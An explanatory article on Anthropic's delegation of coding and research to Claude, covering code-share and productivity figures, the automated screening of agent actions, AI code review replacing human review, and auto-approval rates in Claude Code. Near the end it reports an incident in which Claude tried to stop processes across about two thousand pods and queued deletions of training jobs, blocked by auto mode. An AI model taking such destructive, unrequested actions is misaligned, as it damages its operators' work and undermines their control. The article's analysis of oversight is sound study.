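Inside a company, the person who runs an agent and the person who reviews its code work for the same employer, which also owns the result, so reviewers don't have to guess whether a stranger's PR is worth reading. If trust in agents depends on knowing who sent the work, companies should delegate more to agents than open-source projects do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, has published unusually detailed figures on its delegation to agents. Like most company figures on AI, they describe the company's own product, and outsiders can check few of them.

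### Code that Claude wrote

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) links the figure to the company's S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public in the US. Output per engineer was 45 times its 2024 level, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

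Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in May 2026, the company could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code. Its leaders had already put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other programs generated. If September's figure uses the broader count, Claude's share may have risen less since May than it seems.

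The output figures are hard to reconcile too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Going from eight to 45 times would require more than fivefold growth in one quarter, so the two figures may not count the same thing. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside estimate that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

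An agent can write most of a company's code without people writing any less. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If she still does, and Claude now writes another 900, Claude's share is 90% even though she has handed over none of her old work.

### Work that Claude led

Claude's share is much lower when measured by how much of the work it leads. In August 2026, it led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%, according to Soni (2026) in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

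These figures use a scale from Epoch AI. The 26% is the share of tasks at level AL4, as iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and used its own models to rate the work.

Such ratings depend on what counts as leading. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Claude worked out the method, but the engineer chose the problem, so a rater could reasonably credit either of them with leading.

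METR used internal evidence to examine how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them, and METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

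### Decisions without a person

The share of code that agents write and the share of work they lead don't measure how often software acts without a person's decision. The invented teams below use the same agent for the same work but differ in who approves it. The last row is a dependency bot in a project that automatically merges the bot's updates.

| | Code written by software | Work led by software | Merged without a person's decision |
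|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team where people approve every change | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| Team where AI alone approves minor changes | 95% | 26% | 40% |
| Dependency bot with auto-merge | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Many companies seem to use agents to write code without trusting them to lead the work. In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations used coding agents for production code, but only 42% trusted them to lead development work, even with human oversight.

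At Anthropic, software now makes almost all the decisions about whether agents may take individual actions. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened each action before it happened. It made more than a billion such decisions that month, or almost 400 a second, which is far too many for people to make. About one in 47,000 decisions blocked the action, for a total of at least 21,000 blocks. Most of the actions were probably trivial, such as opening a file, and a single merge into the core of a product may involve more authority than thousands of them.

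The closest figure for merges comes from the team that makes Claude Code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu said that Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, lands 65% of the team's product PRs. Landing a PR means getting it merged, but the figure doesn't show who approved it. Claude Tag also doesn't need a request for each task. A team can tell it once to fix the bugs that people report in a channel, and it then opens a PR for each new bug and notifies the engineer who last worked on that code.

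### Who approves the code

Human review is difficult to sustain at this pace. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, submitted 22 PRs one day in January and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Reviewing all 49 for 15 minutes each would have taken more than 12 hours. Across Anthropic, merges per day have grown more than tenfold, and the company had to replace the system that stores its code. If each review took as long as before, its engineers would need more than ten times as many hours to review the code.

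The Claude Code team no longer has a person read every change. An AI reviewer checks each PR and often does most of the reviewing. Important parts of the product, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that Claude receives), have code owners who must approve any PR that touches them. A code owner always reads the code for the most critical changes, but the AI's review is increasingly enough for changes to what Wu calls the "outer layers".

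The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. Once the AI reviewer was catching every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team examines the PR that caused it, improves the reviewer and adds the PR to a set of test cases. The team runs each new model on the whole set before adopting it.

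Checking the AI reviewer against known faults gives a team a better basis for extending authority than a merge rate does. But even a perfect score shows only that the reviewer caught every issue somebody knows about. A fault that both people and the AI miss isn't counted until it causes trouble. The number of issues also matters, because a reviewer that has caught 30 out of 30 could still be missing up to one in ten.

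Anthropic has also estimated that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the estimate doesn't show that Claude is a worse reviewer than people. It also doesn't show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss, which a company would need to know before removing human reviewers.

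Anthropic advises customers to have AI review every PR in the same way and have engineers judge only whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up websites, has a similar system. When an engineer opens a merge request (a PR), up to seven AI reviewers check it, each for a different concern, such as security, performance or documentation. Another agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. Cloudflare reports that the system has handled tens of thousands of merge requests, approving clean code and blocking merges when it finds serious problems. Letting an AI block a merge is less risky than letting it approve one, since a mistaken block mostly wastes time. Microsoft's .NET team was more cautious and had people approve its agent's PRs.

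An acceptance rate from such a company would be weak evidence about any of these rules. Claude can respond to review comments on its own PRs, so it can keep revising a change until the reviewer is satisfied. The company might then merge almost every PR, whether a code owner or another copy of Claude reviewed it.

### How often users let Claude Code act alone

Claude Code edits files and runs commands. In early 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

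Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

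Individual users may change less than the rise in auto-approval suggests. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent from the start may have used it more. Some users may also have needed time to find the setting.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the other result, because these figures follow a group over several months in which the models also improved.

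The study also covers programs that customers build on Claude. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude itself classified these actions, without access to any checks that customers made later.

Auto-approval measures delegation more directly than a merge rate does, because a user who turns it on gives up decisions before knowing what the agent will do.

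But these decisions concern how the agent works, and the user may still control what happens to the result. A developer might let Claude run every command and then read each line before merging, or approve each command by hand and merge the code unread. The study doesn't cover code review outside Claude Code, and it can't show whether people who approve actions by hand actually read them.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Still, Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading, and the prompts probably got less attention than the plans despite their higher acceptance rate. The difference also fits Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people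 made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. On August 14, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The share of sessions without manual approval is now a weaker sign of trust, because many users get auto mode without choosing it. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

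### Safeguards and pressure inside a company

A company has better reasons to accept an agent's work than a volunteer maintainer does, because it benefits from the changes it has to maintain and knows which employee asked for them. At Anthropic, colleagues can also watch each other work with Claude in shared Slack channels, which Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team believes reduces slop.

The team can also catch more faults before they reach the public. It has built an environment in which Claude can operate and test Claude Code, which few volunteer projects have the resources to do. New features go to Anthropic's employees and some early customers first, and the team releases a feature only if enough of them keep using it. That should expose faults that annoy people, but it may miss ones they can't see, such as security flaws.

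Mistakes are often easier to undo as well. A company can restore an earlier version of a service it runs, while a library's maintainers can't recall the copies other projects have installed. But some damage is permanent in either setting. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. Code review would not have caught them, because they acted directly on running machines without going through a PR.

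Reviewers can also be less independent when they work for the company whose agent wrote the code. An open-source maintainer can reject a PR without harming her income, but an employee who holds up a change delays her company's product. Anthropic also has a financial interest in delegating work to agents because it sells them. It advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more PRs with it, though the most enthusiastic users may have adopted it first.

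The pressure extends to research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If he is right, Anthropic would have a strong reason to let Claude lead more of its research even if its staff doubted the results.
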